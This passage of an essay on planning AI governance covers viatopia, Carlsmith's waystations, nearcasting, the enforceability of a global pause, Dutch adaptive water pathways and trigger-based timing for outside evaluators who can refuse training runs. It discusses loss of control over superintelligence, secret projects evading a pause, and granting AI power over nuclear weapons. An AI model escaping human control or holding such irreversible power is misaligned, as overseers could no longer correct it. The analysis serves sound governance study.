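In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), William MacAskill starts from society as a whole and defines viatopia as an intermediate state in which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future is. He compares society to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know to climb to higher ground and look around.

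MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism and protopianism. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but later generations have found many of their designs appalling. Protopians solve the most urgent problems one by one, without a broader vision of the future. MacAskill likes much about this approach but thinks it won't be enough during a transition to superintelligence, when many huge problems arrive at once. For example, people will have to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

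To describe viatopia without describing the final future, MacAskill adapts John Rawls's idea of primary goods, the things that rational people want whatever else they want. For a society, these might include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. Viatopia would also keep many futures possible and help people reflect on their values. One version is the "long reflection", which he and Toby Ord proposed earlier, in which people in a safe and stable world debate what the best society would be before they try to build it.

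MacAskill calls the list provisional. As it stands, it doesn't settle the choice he poses to the protopians, because it includes both wealth and low risk. A government deciding whether to speed up or slow down would still need to know how much wealth to give up for lower risk. It would also struggle to tell whether it had reached viatopia, since being "on track" depends on what happens later.

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) addresses the narrower problem of how to avoid losing control of superintelligent AI. His waystations are intermediate milestones that people can plan towards. They include a global halt to frontier AI development, AI systems that do safety research, human minds copied into computers, a coalition of safety-minded countries, and a ban on autonomous general agents. He plans only as far as safe access to the benefits of a minimal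 form of superintelligence.

Carlsmith compares the task to exploring a dark cave coated in toxic slime. The explorers need a heat lamp to melt the slime (progress on safety), a flashlight to see it (the ability to evaluate risk), and the self-control to stand still until the way is clear (restraint in building more capable systems). A waystation should improve at least one of these, and it should be clear why reaching it makes the rest of the path much easier.

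He also objects to planning around a "pivotal act", one decisive action that somebody performs with a powerful AI, which is roughly what MIRI's fourth and fifth steps describe. The same improvement could come from many people each doing something small, and a planner looking for a single heroic act may overlook them.

Chris Leong suggested in a comment that some waystations are also "endgames", where the risk from AI stays negligible for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. AI systems that do safety research are not an endgame, because rivals would soon have similar systems and might use them to build more powerful AI instead. The developers would also need some kind of halt to give the research time to produce results.

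| Intermediate state | Who would bring it about | How people would recognise it | Hardest requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable period after the acute risk | A careful AI project with a technical lead | Unclear | Recognisable |
| 20 years without superintelligence | Governments, then international institutions | Inspectors find no sign of it | Stable |
| Viatopia | Society as a whole | A provisional list of conditions | Recognisable |
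| AI systems that do safety research | AI developers | Tests of the research | Stable |

### If it happened in a world like today's

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky proposed another way to shorten the distance, which he called *nearcasting*. It means working out what people should do if the key events, such as the arrival of transformative AI, happen in a world otherwise much like the present one. The name comes from election "nowcasts", which estimate who would win if people voted today. In his example, a fictional company called Magma has good reason to think it could build transformative AI within about a year, using methods like those already in use. It can delay by 6 to 24 months for safety without a less careful rival overtaking it.

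Nearcasting drops the assumption of slow change by setting its scenario in the near future, so the planner doesn't have to guess how companies, laws and computer chips will develop over thirty years. It still assumes a planner who lasts, but only for Magma's two years, and it makes that planner unusually secure. Anthropic's 2026 policy of not pausing without a significant lead shows how much depends on the head start Karnofsky gives Magma.

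A nearcast can test whether a goal is reachable, though it doesn't supply the goal. Someone who wants 20 years without superintelligence can ask what would happen if a company were a year away from building it now. Karnofsky thought the real transition would probably be less abrupt than his scenario, and that any nearcast would later look silly in some respects. He hoped people would repeat the exercise and see which advice still held. His version predates ChatGPT, so a planner today would have to redo the exercise from a very different starting point.

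### A long pause

A global pause seems the most direct way to keep options open. Until someone builds superintelligence, people can still decide whether to build it and what they want from it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, examines the idea in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

He thinks rival countries may be less trapped in a race than they appear. In his example, a country faces a 50% risk of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, the country does better to race too. If the rival is going slowly, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so the country may well prefer to go slowly as well. Two countries could therefore both keep going slowly, provided each believes the other will. This no longer holds if one government doesn't take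 the risk seriously.

Keeping to a pause is harder than agreeing on one. A few companies control the supply of advanced chips, so governments can monitor that supply. But algorithms also improve, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a hidden project with a tenth of the leader's computing would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. A pause might slow algorithmic progress, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could hold for at least a few years, but is much less confident about decades.

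To stop research on algorithms too, inspectors would have to know what researchers were doing all over the world, including in hostile countries. Carlsmith finds that prospect much more frightening than control of chips. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett thinks that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He also expects that such a regime would create distrust and corruption that outlast it, much as political attitudes in eastern Germany still differ from those in the west.

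The pause could also entrench whoever enforced it. Rival powers have no neutral body comparable to a national aviation regulator, which approves aircraft without building any. To judge whether a new AI system is safe, inspectors may have to see its secrets, and each country will expect the other's inspectors to pass them on. This makes it more likely that a single joint project or one dominant country would enforce the pause, and it could end up with the most advanced AI and the power to forbid everyone else's. If it then wanted the pause to continue, nobody would be strong enough to overrule it.

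A long pause is fairly easy to recognise and might be reachable, but it does badly on correction. *AI 2040*, a scenario AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is an attempt to fix this. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026). The two governments audit each other's data centres and jointly raise a shared limit on AI capability, while existing companies keep training the models. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as able as the best human experts and use it to work on controlling superintelligence.

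Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text and openly supports it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the plan doesn't wait longer. Arms treaties tend to collapse after a few decades at most. The plan assumes that 1.5% of existing chips stay hidden, and a secret project could use them to gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than ten years. Ordinary hardware would also improve until almost anyone could train a dangerous model. An intermediate state for AI may therefore have a latest safe exit date as well as an earliest one. If the safety research takes longer than the agreement can last, no length of pause will work.

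Rodriguez and Cox, who present the scenario for a podcast, describe its cautious decade as "keeping the whole thing reversible". But around 2040, once people are very certain that the AI systems are fully aligned, governments give the systems the final say over nuclear weapons and the power to block coups. It is hard to see how people could take these powers back if they turned out to be wrong about the alignment.

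### When nobody wants to leave

Barnett's historical cases show that a temporary ban can end soon or lead to a permanent one. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months, but became part of a plan to close every reactor. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that a legal restriction with no fixed end date will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years.

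The campaign group PauseAI replies in *Mitigating pause failures* that governments can state beforehand when development should resume, and that its proposal covers only the largest general models. It also doesn't want to put all AI development in one organisation. But its condition for resuming is that people can build provably safe AI. Barnett doubts that anyone could meet such a standard for decades, or perhaps centuries, and if nobody can, the pause becomes permanent in practice.

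Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and adding sunset clauses, which end an agreement unless its members renew it. If the United States and China both have to agree to a renewal, either can refuse, which prevents the other from keeping it in the pause forever but also lets one country restart the race. If a single body can renew the pause alone, the race is less likely to restart, but that body is more likely to stay in power. The details of the clause determine how much stability people give up for openness, so they deserve as much attention as the pause itself.

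Even a harmless intermediate state gives some people a reason to stay in it. The company that owns Zealand's hot-water pipes would probably oppose subsidies for household heat pumps in 2040, because it would lose the households that bought them as customers.

### Whose good futures?

People who disagree about the final future may also disagree about how to get there. For example, someone who is seriously ill may oppose a ten-year pause because it could deprive them of a cure, while someone who never wants superintelligence may oppose it because they see it as preparation for something that should never be built.

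How long to pause also depends on whose interests count. Carlsmith notes that about 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at perhaps 0.1%. He assumes, for simplicity, that safe superintelligence would end both risks. Suppose that superintelligence would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe today, and that research halves this risk every two years. After six years the risk is 2.5%, and one more year would lower it by about 0.73 percentage points. That is slightly less than the yearly death rate, so somebody who counts only people alive today would stop waiting. Somebody who counts only the survival of civilisation would wait about twelve years in total.

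An intermediate state is therefore never neutral between all values, but it can still reduce the disagreement. Supporters of biogas and supporters of heat pumps can both vote for the pipes, and only people who want every house to produce its own heat have to lose. Each side also has to consider what happens if it refuses, because someone else may then choose the future.

### Words that everyone can accept

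People can easily agree on a vague goal while disagreeing about what it means, as they did with the word "sustainable" in British energy policy. "Keeping options open" could hide disagreement in the same way. For example, a company that releases a model's weights gives users more options but removes the option of recalling the model.

MacAskill could fairly answer that his essay only introduces the concept and that he has promised details in later ones. A concept can be useful before it is precise, but a government can't vote on it until it is. A planner can check whether an intermediate state is specific enough by looking for a serious proposal that it rules out. For example, twenty years without superintelligence rules out the stated plans of several companies. *AI 2040* is detailed enough for readers to object to its handling of nuclear weapons. This is an advantage because people can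 debate the issue now instead of in 2039.

### Closing the gap

Dave Snowden, who founded a consultancy that works on complex systems, criticised the structure of backcasting in a post for The Cynefin Co (2012). He placed it in a tradition of defining an ideal end state and trying to close the gap between the present and that state. He also pointed out that backcasting, like forecasting, assumes causality. The planner has to suppose that each step will cause the next.

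Snowden accepted that this can work in energy policy, where scientists and engineers can determine whether the steps are feasible even if political support is uncertain. Engineers can calculate how much heat a pipe will deliver to a Zealand suburb, but there is no similar way to work out whether an inspection treaty would make China and the United States trust each other more, or what either would do with an AI system as capable as its best scientists.

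Aiming for an intermediate state answers the complaint about ideals, but only part of the complaint about causes, because the planner still has a gap to close, though a shorter one. If each step has an 80% chance of working, a three-step plan succeeds 51% of the time and an eight-step plan 17%. Carlsmith's advice to work towards several waystations at once also helps, because better tests for dangerous AI are worth having even if the pause they were meant to support never happens. A planner who relies on a single chain of steps has no such fallback, and MIRI had to replace most of its chain within six years.

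## Routes governed by conditions instead of dates

An intermediate state gives planners a nearer goal, but the steps towards it usually still have dates, and AI could make those dates too early or too late. A planner can keep the goal and replace the dates with triggers, which are observable conditions agreed beforehand that set off a step or a change of route. For example, Zealand's council could ban new oil boilers as soon as the region has enough trained installers to fit a heat pump whenever a boiler fails. If the training goes well, the ban might come in 2027. The council would still keep 2030 as the latest date for the ban, to avoid scrapping boilers early.

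Dutch water managers have a similar problem, because the sea could rise by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100. They want a country that neither floods nor runs short of fresh water, but they do not know when each measure will become necessary.

### Ten steps at a Dutch lake

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) set out a ten-step method for such cases in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* and tried it on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies large parts of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods.

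1. *Define success.* For the next 100 years there should be no floods, no harm to nature, and a water shortage no more than about once in ten years.
2. *Find the gaps.* The planner works out what would happen in several scenarios if policy stayed the same, and compares this with the goal.
3. *List possible actions.* Managers could raise the lake in spring to store more water, let it fall further in droughts, or reduce demand, for instance by having farmers grow crops that tolerate salt and drought.
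4. *Estimate how long each action will work.* An action reaches its tipping point when it no longer meets the goal, and the date when this happens is its sell-by date. Raising the lake by 10 centimetres would be enough until 2050 or 2060, while raising it by 1.1 metres would be enough beyond 2100.
5. *Draw a map of the routes.* It looks like a metro map. Each line is an action that ends at its tipping point, with stations where the planner can change to another line.
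6. *Choose two to four preferred routes*, to suit people with different values.
7. *Set signposts and triggers.* A signpost is a quantity to watch, and the trigger is the value at which the planner acts.
8. *Write the plan.* It lists what to do now, what can wait, and what to do now so that the postponed actions stay possible.
9. *Carry out the first actions.*
10. *Monitor the signposts*, and leave the other actions alone until a trigger goes off.

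Planners who use this method can be wrong about dates without doing much harm. Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that existing policy would meet the goal for about 30 years, but newer modelling suggested about 50. A planner who had scheduled major works for year 30 would have built them 20 years early, whereas one waiting for a trigger would have waited longer.

People who disagree about the later steps can also share the first ones. Haasnoot and colleagues drew separate routes for people who trust government control, people who put the environment first and people who prefer markets, and all three groups could agree to start by using water more efficiently. Raising the lake much higher, the most disruptive change, is unnecessary before about 2080, so for now the planner only needs building rules that leave room for it.

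There is little evidence for the method. Haasnoot and colleagues heavily simplified the lake, relied partly on expert judgement for the sell-by dates, and assumed that the climate and the economy would change linearly. The Dutch government's Delta Programme included the case in its guide for planners, which shows that practitioners found it useful. A fair test would take decades and would need a second, conventional plan for comparison.

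### Adding a destination

Adaptive managers treat each policy as an experiment and adjust it in response to the results, but they can do this for a long time without changing anything important. Van der Voorn, Quist and Loorbach (2026), in *Advancing backcasting for transformative water management*, warn that small adjustments can even reinforce the arrangements that made a region vulnerable, and they want backcasting to supply a direction.

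*Backcasting for Transformative Water Management* (Van der Voorn, 2023) combines the two methods in five steps. The planner analyses the problem, including several scenarios for things nobody in the region controls, then agrees on a vision with the people affected and turns it into goals. Working backwards from the goals, the planner looks for actions that work in all the scenarios. In the last step, the planner monitors the results and may return to the first step because of them.

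Van der Voorn compared these steps with a plan for the Breede and Overberg rivers in South Africa. Its vision was "Quality Water for All Forever" by 2030. The plan set a direction for 20 years but specified actions for only five, after which the law required a review. The agency in charge rejected planning based on projected trends and looked for actions that would work in three futures. In one, people cooperate and institutions grow stronger, while in another, society disintegrates and regulators lose control.

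Van der Voorn and colleagues propose nine principles for backcasting under climate change, several of which concern the route. Routes should include tipping points, so that planners know when a route will stop working, and robust elements, which are steps useful on several routes. With both, planners can switch routes without starting again. The vision should be long-term enough to give direction and should lead to small steps that people can take now.

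Planners can find robust elements in a workshop. In *Combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenario development*, Kok, van Vliet and colleagues (2011) compared the four timelines from the European water workshops and found 15 robust elements, meaning ones that could work in all four scenarios. The 13 stakeholders who filled in a questionnaire were satisfied overall, though somewhat more critical of the backcasts and the robust elements than of the scenarios.

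The nine principles come from the literature, including a comparison of ten case studies. Van der Voorn and colleagues call for more cases to develop the principles, and warn that a backcast can fail because its participants lack ambition. Triggers may make this worse, because a planner who doesn't want to act can always promise to act later.

### Reviews at fixed intervals

Control engineers have another way to deal with uncertain timing, called model predictive control. The controller of a chemical plant, for example, may calculate the best settings for the next few hours, apply only the first, measure the result, and recalculate a minute later. This works well when measurements are quick and the valves respond long before the plant has changed much. The South African plan resembles this method, with an interval of five years instead of a minute.

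A scheduled review can catch problems that nobody thought to watch for. If a pest destroyed the drought-tolerant crops around the IJsselmeer, a trigger based on sea level would not go off, but a review would find the damage. Reviews are also easier to budget for than an alarm that could come in any month.

The drawback is again the wait between reviews. If task horizons double every four months, a planner who narrowly decides against acting at one annual review will face systems with eight times the task horizon at the next. It therefore makes sense to use triggers to set off urgent steps at any time, and regular reviews to check whether the triggers are still right.

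### Evaluators who can refuse a training run

Suppose a government wants outside evaluators to have the power to refuse a training run, and wants that power in place before AI systems do most AI research. An outside evaluator is someone the AI company neither employs nor pays. If the evaluator refuses, the company may not start the run or continue it past an agreed checkpoint.

*Legal authority* comes just before the goal. A company racing its rivals may ignore an evaluator's request to stop, so a law has to make the evaluator's consent a condition of the run. The law also has to define which runs it covers, who hears appeals, and what happens to a company that goes ahead without consent.

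Before the law can take effect, the evaluators need *an agreed standard of evidence*. Without one, they could refuse any run or none, and a court would have no basis for deciding an appeal. The standard has to cover what happens when the evidence is unclear. Requiring the company to show that a run is safe gives it a reason to supply evidence, whereas letting the run go ahead unless the evaluators prove it dangerous gives the company a reason to withhold it. Evaluators can't test a model before it exists, so the evidence available before a run has to come from earlier models and forecasts. This is a good reason to have checkpoints during the run as well.

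The first step is *access*, because nobody can write a sensible standard without knowing what evidence a company has. In 2026, Anthropic invited METR's investigators in and gave them a good deal of access while it was preparing to go public. Infobae reports that researchers on both sides still had doubts about how to interpret the data. METR's view of what might slow progress also changed several times during the investigation. Access alone therefore doesn't produce a standard, and the two sides would have to settle some of these doubts before anyone used such data to stop a run.

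Access for evaluators is also a robust element, because if AI progress is slow, they will have more time to learn from what they see.

### When to begin

Assume that the three steps together take 12 months and that the evaluators have to be ready when the task horizon reaches 160 hours, or four 40-hour weeks. The 160-hour figure is an assumption, not an estimate, and the right figure could be several times higher or lower.

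The lead time is the time between the decision to act and the finished measure. Let *N* be the task horizon at which the measure has to be ready, *L* the lead time and *D* the doubling time. The planner has to start when the horizon reaches

*S* = *N* × 2^(−*L*/*D*)

With a four-month doubling time, the horizon doubles three times in 12 months, so the planner has to start when the horizon reaches 160 ÷ 8 = 20 hours. With a seven-month doubling time, it doubles 1.7 times, and the planner can wait until it reaches 160 ÷ 3.28, or about 49 hours. The table gives the starting point for other lead times.

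| Lead time | Start at, if horizons double every 4 months | Start at, if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 95 hours | 119 hours |
| 12 months | 20 hours | 49 hours |
| 24 months | 2.5 hours | 15 hours |
| 36 months | 19 minutes | 4.5 hours |

A planner who assumes 160 hours when the true figure is 80 will start one doubling time too late, which is four or seven months. A wrong guess about the lead time can be worse. A planner who needs more than three years, as the European Union did for its AI Act, should have started before Claude Opus 4.5 came out, whichever doubling time is right.

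The planner also has to choose which of the two doubling times to plan for without knowing which is right. If the planner starts at 20 hours and the doubling time turns out to be seven months, the horizon takes 21 months to reach 160 hours, and the evaluators are ready nine months early. If the planner waits for 49 hours and the doubling time turns out to be four months, the horizon reaches 160 hours in about seven months, and the evaluators are five months late. The horizon is about 390 hours by the time they can refuse anything. Starting at 20 hours is better unless having evaluators nine months early would do more harm than lacking them for five months.

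Estimated doubling times also depend on the tasks used in the test. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That change alone lowers the starting point for a 12-month measure from about 35 hours to about 23.

Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a doubling time is estimated from years in which models crossed this easy range, it may be too short for the increase from 20 hours to 160.

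### A trigger beyond the end of the scale

It is unclear from METR's figures whether either starting point has been reached. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The central estimate is below both starting points, but the interval includes both.

Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. If its horizon really was 12 hours, the frontier would have reached 20 hours in about May 2026 with a four-month doubling time. With a seven-month doubling time, the frontier would reach 49 hours in about April 2027. In late November 2026, the planner therefore either is six months late or has five months left.

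A newer reading would normally help, but both starting points lie above 16 hours, the most that METR's older set of tasks can reliably measure. METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it added to its tracker in May 2026. A planner who had set the trigger at 20 hours could have watched this measure for years without seeing a reliable reading above it, however capable the models became.

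METR has since extended its tests to include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's evaluations of public models from November. They add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

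Longer tasks only postpone the problem. A set of tasks that reached 160 hours instead of 16 would last another 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower. It would also be expensive to build, because each person attempting a 160-hour task for comparison has to work on it for a month.

Another test was also imprecise near the top of its scale. *Think Fast* measured the length of tasks that models can do without first writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra came close to the maximum on its tasks, so the model's horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. At a four-month doubling time, that range covers almost a year of progress, nearly the whole lead time in the evaluator example.

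The same test provides some of the best evidence against fixed dates. Its makers used data up to April 2026 to predict a horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They estimated that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably had a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. A step planned for 2030 could have come more than three years too late, but a planner waiting for the horizon to reach 7 minutes would have known to act.

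### Triggers that nobody can observe

Some of these plans fail because the planner can't tell whether the condition holds. Haasnoot and colleagues point out that the highest river flows vary so much from year to year that a few decades of measurements may not reveal a change in the climate. In the Breede-Overberg case, people had long assumed there was enough water, but the data on water use were ten years old, and farmers had greatly expanded irrigation since then.

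Outsiders mostly see released AI models. Zvi notes that, based on those alone, one can still argue that progress at Anthropic has barely sped up apart from one jump, but that the argument fails once unreleased models are included. In its report on Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 times. According to Infobae, METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that were not yet public.

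The planner can watch a measure closer to the goal, which in the example concerns who does AI research. A task horizon is only a rough guide to that. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adds newer data to his case against relying on benchmarks. He writes that the horizon at an 80% success rate on OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on benchmarks implied. Results from METR's new tasks also support this case. Newsroom America reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

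The planner could therefore set the trigger at a share of real research tasks that AI completes without help, say a quarter. But the companies hold those records, and evaluators can't tell whether the trigger has been met without them, so access has to come first, unconditionally. METR's higher estimate is direct evidence that access changes what outsiders can see, though it comes from one investigation at one company.

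The planner should also decide in advance to treat a trigger as reached when its measure hits the upper limit of what it can record. With the old 16-hour limit, this rule would have started the work about five weeks too early at the faster doubling time and 11 months too early at the slower one. This arithmetic is the only support for the rule, but it shows how early a false alarm would start the work.

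### Lead times longer than the warning

A trigger can also work as designed but come too late, usually because the planner has left out some of the delays. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and publishes horizons only for models that are already public. Suppose measurement takes a month and the committee that reads the results meets every three months. The total delay can then reach 16 months instead of 12, and the starting points fall to 10 hours and about 33 hours. On the central estimate, Opus 4.6 had already passed the 10-hour starting point in February 2026.

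Moving the trigger earlier helps only if the new starting point is still in the future. Otherwise the planner has to shorten the lead time by doing the slow parts in advance. A legislature could pass the law now and let a regulator bring the evaluators' powers into force within three months. If the standard and the access were also ready, the trigger could be set at 95 or 119 hours instead of 20 or 49.

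The IJsselmeer plan uses the same approach. Its building rules leave room for the lake to rise, and when sluices or dams need replacing, engineers can design the new ones for different water levels. The arithmetic strongly supports shortening the lead time, but the lake plan is only an illustration and can't show that legislators would pass a law whose main effect might never come into force.

### A planner who ignores the trigger

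The planner may see the trigger in time and still do nothing. Zvi reports that in November 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR compared her colleagues' findings with Anthropic's safety policy and wrote that the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. She may be wrong, and either way her reading doesn't oblige the company to do anything. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause, which showed that a company can rewrite its own conditions.

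Vague triggers make this easier. Haasnoot and colleagues observe that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague on purpose, and suggest working through several numerical versions to see what each would require. In the evaluator example, a government could compare what would happen if AI did a quarter, a half or three-quarters of the research unaided. This would make it harder for the politicians to claim later that the threshold had meant something else.

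It also helps if the person who checks whether the trigger has been met does not bear the burden of acting on it, and if the next step follows automatically unless someone stops it. The evidence for this is mixed. The EU's duties for high-risk AI were due to start automatically, but legislators postponed them. To do so, they had to pass an amending law, whereas a company can ignore its own threshold without telling anyone.

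A planner who has missed a trigger may get another chance. Haasnoot and colleagues expect more public support for costly water measures after a dry year, and advise having the plans ready beforehand. A serious AI incident might create a similar opportunity to pass a law on training runs, provided that somebody has already drafted it.
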